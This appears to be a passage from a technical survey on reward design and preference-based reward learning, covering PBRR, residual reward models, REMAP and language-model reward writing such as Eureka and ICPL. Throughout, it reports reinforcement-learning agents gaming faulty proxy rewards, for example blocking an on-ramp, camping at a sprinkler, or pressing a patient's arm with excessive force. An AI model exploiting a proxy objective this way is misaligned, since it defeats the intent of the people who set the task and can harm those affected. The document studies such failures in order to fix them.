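A high crash penalty can teach an inexperienced driving agent never to move, which is one reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. They also found that 13 of 19 publications rewarded how the agent drove as well as the results. One reward favoured steering straight at all times, and another penalised changing lanes, even though a car should change lanes when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the roadside.

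All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to be fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

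A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Almost all participants (97%) chose a more complicated reward, and 53% submitted one that encouraged the wrong behaviour for some positions of the food and water. One person gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because drinking earns a safe 0.3 per step, while a trip to the food can leave the agent hungry and thirsty far from the water, losing 1 per step on the way back.

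That person ranked the four situations from worst to best, as 83% of the participants did in some form. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards. Ho and colleagues saw the same habit in people training virtual dogs. Trial and error also led participants to choose rewards that suited particular algorithms. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with another standard algorithm.

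The rewards supplied with widely used benchmarks can be faulty too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), nine of 67 trained policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the standard reward, but the two raters, both co-authors, found all nine unnatural. A robot programmed to hop while facing backwards earned a comparable reward for "walking". In another benchmark, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

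### Learning only the correction

The usual remedy is to watch the trained agent, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the editing with *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR). It keeps the person's proxy and uses comparisons to learn a correction g:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Any true reward can be written as the hand-written proxy plus a correction, so the formula doesn't restrict what the true reward can be. The method is useful if the proxy is badly wrong about only a few transitions, because correcting those should take fewer labels than learning the whole reward.

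The person also supplies a reference policy, perhaps a set of rough rules or an older controller. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent trains on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy alone.
2. The system records several trajectories from this agent and the same number from the reference policy.
3. The person compares each of the agent's trajectories with each of the reference policy's.
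4. The system fits a new correction to all the labels collected so far.

Even one trajectory from the reference policy, here an ordinary driver, lets the person reject blocking the ramp altogether. If every trajectory showed a blocked ramp, they could only say which blockade was less bad.

### Why the correction lowers rewards

When the proxy ranks two trajectories the wrong way round, the system can raise the reward of the better one or lower the reward of the worse one. Both changes fit the person's answer. PBRR favours lowering, through a loss with three terms:

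$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated with the corrected reward. The other two terms penalise changes to the proxy. With g(τ) for the total discounted correction along trajectory τ, they are

$$L^{+} = \text{average of } g(\tau^1)^2 + g(\tau^2)^2, \qquad L^{-} = \text{average of } g(\tau^{\text{preferred}})^2$$

L⁺ applies to pairs that the original proxy ranked as the person did, and discourages any change to either trajectory's reward. L⁻ applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and discourages changes only to the reward of the trajectory the person preferred, so the system can lower the rejected trajectory's reward without a penalty.

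Suppose the proxy return is 8 for blocking the ramp and 6 for the reference policy's clumsy merging. The person prefers the merging. The agent could also let cars alternate smoothly, which has a proxy return of 7, but it has never tried this.

| Correction | Merging | Blocking | Predicted chance that the person prefers merging | L⁻ | Best behaviour under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 0.12 | 0 | Blocking |
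| Raise merging by 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 16 | Clumsy merging |
| Lower blocking by 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0 | Alternating |

Raising the reward for merging and lowering the reward for blocking both reduce the cross-entropy loss from 2.13 to 0.13, but only raising the merging reward adds a penalty. Raising it would also have taught the agent to copy a mediocre driver. With the blocking reward lowered instead, alternating has the highest return, so the agent tries alternating in the next round.

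This works best when the proxy is too generous, rewarding something useless or harmful. If it undervalues something good, the agent may never discover that. Suppose an even better way of merging has a proxy return of only 5. After the correction, the agent alternates, the person prefers this to clumsy merging, and the proxy already ranks them the same way. Nothing prompts a further change, so the agent never tries the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example with this flaw. To let the correction depart from their assumption, they divide the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by the number of labels that agree with the proxy, so the penalties weaken as those labels accumulate.

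### Tests on four hackable rewards

The team used four simulated tasks from an existing set of reward-hacking tests.

| Task | Proxy reward | What an agent trained on it does | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Mean speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few drives by a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Pandemic rules | Health and economy, but not the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
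| Insulin for diabetes | Mainly the cost of treatment | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The researchers compared PBRR with five other methods. One used no labels and trained on the proxy reward while keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one as Christiano and colleagues had done and the other with the agent kept close to the reference policy. The last two learned a correction to the proxy reward with the ordinary preference loss, one with that restriction and one without. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of the restriction, which gave the restricted baselines help that PBRR did not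 have.

After two rounds of labels, PBRR did much better than every baseline on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic control, it only equalled learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each. The other methods were often unstable, and new labels sometimes made their agents worse.

In the tomato grid, the true reward counts a tomato only the first time the agent waters it. After 1,800 labels, the method trained from scratch had learned that people prefer trajectories with more tomatoes, and it rewarded the agent for standing on any tomato square, so the agent stopped on one and stayed there. The method that learned a correction with the ordinary loss started with an agent that went to the sprinkler, and it compared only that agent's trajectories. It therefore learned to reward the three tomatoes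 on the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

The main results are averages over three random seeds, which is few for methods this unstable. The researchers later ran six more seeds, but for fewer rounds on every task except the tomato task. With all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic control. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR on any task once labelling had begun. Traffic control was the only task on which the other correction methods caught up with PBRR when they used its loss, so choosing trajectories for contrast seems to matter less there.

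Further tests varied the reference policy and the proxy reward, which the person supplies. An untrained reference policy that acted at random worked about as well as the original ones, which suggests that the reference policy only has to behave differently from the agent. The proxy matters more, since PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid when a random neural network replaced it. Proxies that were too strict still worked, although the one for the tomato grid needed more labels. The hand-written reward therefore provides useful information even when an agent trained on it behaves terribly.

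### Labels, and training for longer

A program produced all the labels by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. It compared whole trajectories, or thirds of them in the diabetes task, because a short clip's total reward poorly predicts which clip people prefer. A person would find these comparisons much harder than choosing between two backflips. In the pandemic task, they would have to weigh infections, the economy and political cost over 192 decisions for each of 6,241 pairs.

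Two rounds of that task require 12,482 labels, which would take 10 to 17 hours even at the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on each pair of clips. PBRR therefore needs few labels only compared with competing methods. Much of the labeling is redundant, though. The 361 pairs in a round of traffic control come from just 38 trajectories, which someone with consistent preferences could rank with about 150 well-chosen comparisons.

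Labeling mistakes are another risk. On the tomato grid, performance fell when the simulated person was made less reliable, so that a pair with a 90% chance of a correct label had only a 75% chance. A much smaller drop in reliability had no effect.

The researchers also trained new agents on the repaired rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave equal or better results. In the diabetes task, the new agents at first performed nearly as well as possible, but got worse when they trained for much longer than agents had during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is a fragile safeguard for a system that gives insulin, because the labels correct only the faults that agents found during the repair, and an agent trained for longer can find others. Further rounds of comparison with the stronger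 agent might repair those too, but someone would first have to notice the decline without a true reward to measure it.

An engineer can still read the proxy reward after the repair, but the correction g is a neural network. To find out what changed, the engineer has to look for transitions where g is large, which is easy on a grid but difficult when the state consists of 312 numbers.

### What the guarantees assume

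One set of theorems shows that, for a version of PBRR, the agent's total shortfall relative to the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. An earlier method had the same guarantee up to a constant factor, so the theorems don't prove that keeping a proxy saves labels. They assume that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also require the system to compare the policies it is most uncertain about whenever comparing the agent with the reference policy is not informative enough. The four experiments left out this extra exploration, and most of their true rewards were not weighted sums of known features.

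Another theorem covers the simpler version. If the agent's best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce has an error-free label based on regret, and that the repaired reward agrees with all these labels. The agent's trajectories have no regret under the repaired reward, so no trajectory from the reference policy can have less. Given the labels, these pairs must rank the same way under the true reward, so the agent cannot be worse than the reference.

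The experiments used a sample of trajectories and noisy labels based on total reward, so they did not meet this theorem's assumptions, although the paper describes the experiments as covered. The theorem's guarantee is also modest, because a reference policy that acts at random is easy to match and the agent's policy may never stop changing.

### A correction for robot arms

*Residual Reward Models* also adds a learned correction to a starting reward, but uses the ordinary preference loss and no reference policy. The starting reward can come from a person, a language model or demonstrations. In one walking task, the starting reward only penalises leaning over, so the correction has to supply all the reward for moving forward.

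When a simulated robot arm had to press a button or unlock a door, agents trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised success to 100%. With 500 preference labels instead of the usual 5,000, the method still succeeded at least 85% of the time if a person or a language model had written the starting reward, while PEBBLE, which has no starting reward, succeeded less than 60% of the time.

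The starting reward also helped when some of the labels were wrong. The next table gives success rates for pressing the button when a program provided the labels.

| Labels | No starting reward | Hand-written | Written by a language model | Learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the Bradley-Terry model | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% wrong | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
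| 15% wrong | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

The researchers then moved policies from a simulator to a real arm. For picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the hand-written part of the reward was only the negative distance between gripper and block. After 600,000 training steps, their policy succeeded in 85% of attempts and PEBBLE's policy in none. For pushing a block, the success rates were 70% and 50% at that point, and 95% and 90% after 800,000 steps, so on this easier task the starting reward mostly saved training time. A program again supplied the preference labels.

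These results seem to conflict with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests, where the same idea performed poorly. They suggest that the arm's starting rewards already led it towards the goal, so its own trajectories were worth comparing, whereas the agent at the sprinkler could learn little from its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the arm still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of its starting reward. But a reversed reward is easy to correct, because the correction network receives the starting reward as an input and can learn that low values are good.

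The size of the errors may matter too, because the correction can change the reward by at most 1 per step. That is enough for the arm because its starting rewards are on a similar scale. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this limit in their version of the method. If a proxy reward function gives 5 for a harmful step that should earn 0, the correction can only reduce the reward to 4.

### Predicates as hints about which states matter

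A person can also help a preference learner without writing a reward. A preference label applies to a whole trajectory, so the learner could spread the reward over its states in many ways. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) uses predicates to work out which of those states led to the person's choice.

Their system describes each state by the predicates that are true in it and estimates its importance in two ways. One neural network predicts the last state of a trajectory from the earlier ones, and another takes both trajectories and predicts which one the person chose. In each case, the states that most affect the prediction count as important. Two extra terms in the loss encourage the reward function to concentrate reward on these states. The terms are soft constraints, so clear evidence from the labels can override them.

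The paper reports that the method halves the feedback needed. The evidence comes from a test in which an agent crossed an 8-by-8 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and a program answered every comparison correctly. The method learned a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. When the researchers forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best route, but the new one recovered the true reward more accurately, with an error of 0.54 against 0.82. A version that used raw observations instead of predicates also reached the goal but learned a less accurate reward, so the predicates account for only part of the gain.

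Verma and Metcalf call the study preliminary and report similar benefits in a version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The grid is a weak case for combining symbols with preferences, because one of its eight predicates is "at the bottom right corner", and a person could have used it to state the goal directly instead of answering comparisons. The hints would be more useful for a preference that the predicates help to describe but cannot fully express.

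## Reward machines inferred from comparisons

Verma and Metcalf used predicates to learn more from each comparison, but the symbolic description itself can also be learned from comparisons. An owner who could not write a reward machine for a household task may still be able to say which of two sequences of events is better. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that infers a complete reward machine from such answers and some further help from the teacher.

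Even specialists make mistakes when they write reward machines by hand. Six of the machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues published for a set of crafting tasks allowed two different next states when two events happened in the same step. Hsiung's team had to repair these six before using them as test cases.

### The L* algorithm

REMAP builds on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine from a teacher who answers two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the teacher receives a sequence of events and gives the correct output, which is yes or no in the original version. In an *equivalence query*, the teacher receives a complete proposed machine and either accepts it or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong output.

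L* stores the answers in a table. Each row stands for a history, each column for a possible continuation, and each cell holds the output after both. Histories with identical rows count as the same state, because no answer so far distinguishes them. The table describes a machine once it passes two checks. Adding one event to a known history must lead to a known state, and two histories with identical rows must still have identical rows after the same next event. If a check fails, L* adds a row or a column and makes more queries. Counterexamples also enlarge the table.

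### Variables in place of answers

A teacher who only compares sequences never reveals the value of a table cell, so REMAP fills each cell with a variable. It merges the variables of two sequences if the teacher calls them equally good, and records an inequality if the teacher prefers one. Once the table passes both checks, it defines the machine's states and transitions but not its rewards. A constraint solver then chooses rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, from a list of possible values that the learner and teacher both know in advance.

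The paper's example has two letters, *a* and *b*. The correct output is 1 for any number of *a*'s followed by a single *b*, and 0 for every other sequence. Suppose *a* is a step in which nothing relevant happens and *b* is a step in which the robot puts a cup in the sink. The robot should then receive 1 the first time it puts a cup in the sink and 0 at every other step.

1. The program compares the empty sequence, a and b. The first two tie, so they share a variable x. The teacher prefers b, which gets a variable y, with y > x.
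2. No known state has the value y, so b becomes a second state. The program extends it by one letter and finds that ba and bb both tie with the empty sequence.
3. The table passes both checks. The only possible payouts are 0 and 1, so the solver sets x = 0 and y = 1. In this first machine, any step after a delivery leads back to the start, so a second delivery would earn another 1.
4. The teacher rejects the machine with the counterexample bab, whose correct value is 0.
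5. The program adds bab and its beginnings to the table. The empty sequence and ba both have the value x, but a further b gives y in one case and x in the other. They can't be the same state, so the program adds a column for "followed by b".

| History | Value now | Value after one more b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, a | x | y | Not yet delivered |
| b | y | x | Just delivered |
| ba, bb, bab | x | x | Finished |

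The table now has three different rows, and the teacher accepts the three-state machine built from them. This machine attaches outputs to states, whereas a reward machine attaches them to transitions, but either form can be converted to the other. After conversion, only a starting state and a terminal state remain, joined by a transition that gives a reward of 1 when b happens.

The comparisons determined the reward values here only because there were two possible values. If the possible values had been 0, 1 and 10, three assignments would have satisfied y > x, and the solver would have had to choose one arbitrarily.

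The comparisons also differ from those in the backflip experiment because the teacher judges only the reward at the last step. The teacher therefore has to prefer b, in which the robot delivers the cup, to ba, in which it then does nothing for a step. Most people would call those equally good, but if a teacher did, the program would merge "just delivered" with "finished" and learn the wrong task.

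### What the teacher has to supply

REMAP always ends with the smallest machine that gives the correct output for every sequence. If that machine has n states and there are k possible rewards, REMAP proposes at most n + k − 1 machines, because each rejection reveals either a new state or the correct value of a reward. In the cup example the limit is four, and REMAP needed two. For a fixed set of events, the number of comparisons grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

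Several predicates can be true at once, so each combination counts as a separate letter, and every additional predicate doubles the alphabet. Three predicates give 8 letters and ten give 1,024. The table needs a row for each letter after each known history, and many of these sequences may be physically impossible, such as a cup arriving in a sink while the robot is in another room. A person would have to read the impossible sequences as lists because they can't be filmed.

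The proof also assumes that the teacher can compare any two sequences and always answers consistently. If the teacher mistakenly reports a tie, REMAP merges two variables and has no way to separate them. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

The equivalence query demands the most from the teacher, who has to examine a whole machine, find a sequence on which it is wrong and state the correct reward for that sequence. This requires much more than giving a preference label, and someone who could do it reliably could probably have written the machine themselves.

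An approximate version replaces this inspection with random tests. For the machine to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences, with probability at least 1 − d, the number of tests in the jth check must be at least

$$m_j = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln \frac{1}{d} + j \ln 2\right)$$

With ε and d both set to 0.05, the first check takes 74 sequences and the tenth takes 199. The teacher must know whether the proposed reward for each sequence is correct, so a person would have to make 74 absolute judgements before accepting even the first machine. These judgements are close to the membership queries that REMAP was supposed to avoid.

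The error rate also applies only to sequences drawn in the same way as the tests. In the experiments, the random test sequences averaged five steps. An agent trained on the finished machine looks for the sequence with the highest reward, which may be a long one that the tests almost never included.

### Fourteen tasks and a simulated teacher

Hsiung's team tested REMAP on four tasks in OfficeWorld, the grid in which a robot fetches coffee, and ten in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The tasks included delivering coffee and mail to a particular room, patrolling a set of rooms, and collecting materials in the right order to build a tool. The team ran the approximate version 100 times on each task. Separate tests with patterns of letters included reward machines with 3 to 14 states.

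The exact version recovered the correct machine every time, as the proof guarantees. With sampled tests, the share of correct machines approached 100% as the number of tests per check increased. Agents trained on the learned machines earned less reward than agents trained on the true ones, but the gap shrank towards zero.

For the exact version, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. On that trend, a table with 1,000 sequences would take about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would take exactly 1,000 membership queries. Ties keep the number of comparisons low, since ranking 1,000 items without ties takes at least about 8,500. At three to five seconds each, the 1,460 comparisons would take between 73 minutes and two hours. The sampled version usually needed considerably more comparisons.

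Comparisons therefore require about 50% more questions than direct ratings in this example. The extra questions are worthwhile if people find comparisons much easier, as they probably do when there are many levels of reward. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, "has the robot just finished the job?" is at least as easy to answer as "which of these is better?"

A program, not a person, computed the answer to each question from the correct machine. The experiments therefore confirm that the algorithm works with a perfect teacher, but they don't test how people would cope with its questions. *RLAF* (2025) uses such a program by design and works in the opposite direction. An automaton that someone has already specified ranks the agent's trajectories, and the system learns a reward function from the rankings.

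### Choosing between ratings and comparisons

A system can also combine membership and preference queries. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) assign each kind of query a cost. Their program chooses the next query by weighing its cost against how many candidate specifications the answer should rule out. The specifications are automata that only accept or reject a sequence. To connect the two kinds of answer, the team assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one.

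In the robot example, the agent already knows that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging point. It has to learn that after getting wet, it must visit a dryer before recharging. L* needed 11 membership queries to learn this rule. When a membership query cost four times as much as a comparison, the new method needed fewer membership queries than L* but asked more questions in total. Each time the cost of a membership query doubled, the method replaced some membership queries with an average of 2.03 comparisons each.

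That rate doesn't hold for every task. The team also used the Tomita languages, a standard test set of seven small automata. The following table gives results for three of them, with a membership query weighted 8 and a comparison weighted 1. The weighted totals exclude equivalence queries, and both methods made the same number of those.

| Tomita language | Membership queries, ratings only | Membership queries, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Cost, ratings only | Cost, mixed |
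|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

For language 5, mixing ratings and comparisons cut the cost by more than half compared with ratings alone. For languages 4 and 7, mixing them cost more, because the program asked for about 80 comparisons to save six to ten ratings. The mixed method cost less for the other four languages, though only slightly less for language 1. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions could be improved.

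Their system handles mistakes better than REMAP. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it detects the contradiction and either drops the answers responsible or asks the person to correct them. It asked more questions when the answers contained more errors. The same method can also learn numerical limits, such as how long a passenger will wait and how close the car may come to other vehicles. Programs, rather than people, again supplied all the answers.

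### Judging the total

People are more likely to judge a whole sequence than its last payout. QUINTIC, a later algorithm from *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), lets the teacher compare sequences by the sum, discounted sum or product of their payouts, as well as by the last payout alone. When payouts are summed, delivering the cup ranks equally with delivering it and then waiting, as most people would expect.

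But comparisons of total reward do not always show whether two individual rewards are equal, and identifying states in the table requires knowing this. The program can compare two histories before and after their last step, and compare each history with itself before that step. Even so, the three cases below produce identical answers.

| Total of history 1, before and after its last step | Total of history 2, before and after its last step | Last payouts |
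|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | 1, then 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 3, then 4 | 1, then 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, then 4 | 1, then 2 | 1 and 1 |

In each case, history 1 is better both before and after the step, and both histories improve. QUINTIC has to guess whether the last payouts are equal, build a machine on that guess and go back if the teacher rejects it. It tries short chains of guesses first, which guarantees that it finds the smallest machine. It learned all 25 test machines, but some took a lot of computing time, and with discounted sums it sometimes had more than 1,000 undecided pairs at once.

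QUINTIC also works when the teacher says that a payout is wrong without giving the right one. This removes one of REMAP's least realistic requirements, though the teacher still has to find the counterexample. The learner must also know which rule the teacher uses to add up payouts. Knox and colleagues' van experiment suggests that people may judge by regret instead, which is not one of the four possible rules.

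Sometimes a person does not prefer either of two outcomes but does not consider them equally good either. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore accept "incomparable" as an answer. In their example, the supervisor of a robot bee most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower, but cannot rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids. Recording a tie would wrongly treat these last two outcomes as equally good. Their algorithm learns both the goals and the partial order among them.

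A learner that works from a fixed collection of comparisons cannot request new ones or propose machines for checking. This suits a person who has no time to answer questions during learning, but it makes the problem harder. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any machine with at most a given number of states fits the comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the right machine only if the collection contains enough informative comparisons.

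### Events that the learner takes for granted

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, August 2026) comes closer to practical use, though it relies on ratings and counterexamples instead of comparisons. It learns automata for a Minecraft agent from instructions such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". A language model answers the membership queries by judging whether a sequence fits the instruction, and running a learned skill in the game shows whether it works. People supplied counterexamples only in demonstrations of learned rules, not in the comparisons with other agents.

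The program combines the automaton for a skill with the automaton for a rule, so the agent performs only sequences that both accept. The agent found a diamond and slept at night in all five runs. Voyager, an agent that writes its own code, found a diamond in four of five runs but never followed the rule. With added checks that prompted it to sleep, Voyager followed the rule in two of five runs but found no diamond in either. Five runs is a small sample, but the difference is easy to explain because Voyager's checks ran only when a piece of code finished, whereas the automaton applied the rule throughout.

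Human effort was low because the system chose its events from 1,429 actions, objects and conditions that its programmers had already connected to Minecraft's internal data. Chen and colleagues state that the language model can select from this list but cannot create a new detector. The system therefore cannot learn a rule about an event that is missing from the list, however many answers it receives.

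With REMAP, people compare sequences instead of writing the reward machine, so they don't have to decide which facts belong in the goal and which are only steps towards it. This is useful because many participants in Rani and colleagues' study listed a passing stage of the task as part of the goal. However, REMAP also needs working detectors for facts such as "cup in sink". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* doesn't need these detectors, but it uses information about the policy of an agent that already performs the task. An owner who wants a new task done doesn't have that information. The researchers demonstrated the method only in grid worlds.

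The list of events also determines which preferences the machine can represent. Without a predicate for force or noise, a gentle delivery and a noisy one produce the same sequence of letters, as they did with the hand-written cup machine. If the owner prefers one to the other, that preference looks like an error, although a reward learned directly from clips could have used it.

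## Language and vision models that turn a written goal into a reward

REMAP can learn a task only from events that someone has already built detectors for. Models pretrained on large collections of text, code and images may remove much of that preparation. A person describes the goal in an ordinary sentence, and the model turns it into a reward in one of two ways. In one approach, a language model writes the reward function as code that uses a simulator's variables. In the other, a vision-language model uses camera images to rate how well the robot is achieving the goal.

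### Reward code written by GPT-4

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. The prompt contained a short task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables, such as the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. Each round then had four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs without errors.
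3. A *fitness function*, which came with the task, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and uses them to write the next 16.

The team ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of up to 16 rewards, so the system could try up to 400 rewards per task. The training record helps GPT-4 decide which reward terms to rescale or replace, because a term that stays flat throughout training is probably having no effect. When GPT-4 saw only fitness scores, without this record, the average result on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%.

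The team compared these rewards with ones that researchers had written for 29 tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka beat the experts on 83% of them. In the detailed results, it was equal or better on 24 of the 29, also 83%, so the figure appears to include ties. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of attempts by their fitness, but the benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm to suit the experts' rewards.

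Eureka needs a fitness function, so someone must already be able to score the finished behaviour. For 20 of the tasks, this function was a yes-or-no test of success. GPT-4 turned that sparse test into a reward that an agent could learn from, but it didn't have to infer anyone's preferences.

An engineer can read the resulting code, which is useful because it can contain mistakes. The paper prints one reward for turning an object in a robot hand. In symbols, it is roughly

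$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10f} - 0.2\,p$$

Here d measures how far the object is from its target rotation, and f is its distance from the nearest fingertip. The term p is labeled an angular velocity penalty in the code. It is zero up to a speed ω of 0.5 and e^(−5(ω − 0.5)) above that, so above 0.5 it shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to below 0.01 at 1.5. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward selects against such an error only if the error lowers the score.

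In a further test, a person replaced the fitness function by watching a simulated humanoid run and describing in writing what to change. Twenty people then compared a video of the resulting agent with one of an agent trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the person's comments. It ran slightly slower, but its gait was more stable, as the person had asked.

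### Choosing the best and worst of six videos

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitness function with a person's choices. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each and makes a video of it. The person picks the best and worst videos. The language model then receives the reward functions for those two videos, along with training records and a summary of how the preferred rewards have changed between rounds, and writes six more.

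Each round takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. The table compares this with PEBBLE, which learns its reward from comparisons alone. Higher scores are better, and a program that knew the true score made the choices in every row except the last.

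| Method | Comparisons | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
| Language model, best of 30 rewards without feedback | None | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| ICPL with volunteers | 49 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 |

Most of the reduction in comparisons comes from the language model. Even without feedback, its best reward beat PEBBLE trained on 15,000 error-free comparisons, because the task description and the simulator's code already contained what PEBBLE had to infer. The program's 49 comparisons then raised the scores by 11% to 40%. The gain was smaller when volunteers made the comparisons, and it was only 1% on the humanoid.

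The volunteers had to judge everything from video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. The volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained.

The best test of tacit knowledge was making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The language model's rewards usually produced a strange jump, with the robot lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. The robot left the ground, so this would have counted as a jump under a simple measure. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

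Seventeen of twenty other people preferred this human-guided jump to the best one produced without feedback, which a volunteer had picked from about 180 candidates. They all judged the same pair of videos, so the vote shows that this search succeeded but not how often other searches would. Still, the pretrained model had provided a usable starting point for jumping, and a few choices by a person were enough to improve the style.

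### Preference labels from a vision-language model

Reward code can use only the variables available to it. A simulator provides the position of every joint, but a robot's camera doesn't provide coordinates for the folds in a crumpled cloth. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore works from images. It keeps PEBBLE's training loop but uses a vision-language model to make the comparisons.

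The vision-language model receives the written goal and two images from the agent's practice. It first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to choose the better one or report no clear difference. The system discards pairs with no clear difference and fits a reward to the remaining choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Asking for a choice without the description gave worse results on three of four tasks.

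The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. The method did as well as or better than labels from the benchmark's own reward function on all of them except folding a cloth. It did better on sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also encouraged the robot to grasp the cube, which the task doesn't require.

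The labels were least reliable when the two images showed similar progress. Wang and colleagues compare this to the difficulty people have with similar images, but it is a particular problem for judging small differences in how a task is done. Each image was a still, so it could not show speed. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm invisible so that the model would focus on the object. This helped with the stated goal, but it meant that the labels could not depend on how the arm had moved.

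Asking the same model for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse than asking for comparisons. In the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero, probably because the model had rated almost every image zero. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, uses a different training method and reports that absolute ratings make better use of the model's feedback than comparisons do. The format may therefore matter less than how the system learns from the feedback.

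### Reward models for many robots

RL-VLM-F trains a new reward for every task. More recent systems use one model that takes any instruction and video and returns a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use pretrained models to evaluate robots, though not all are meant to be this general.

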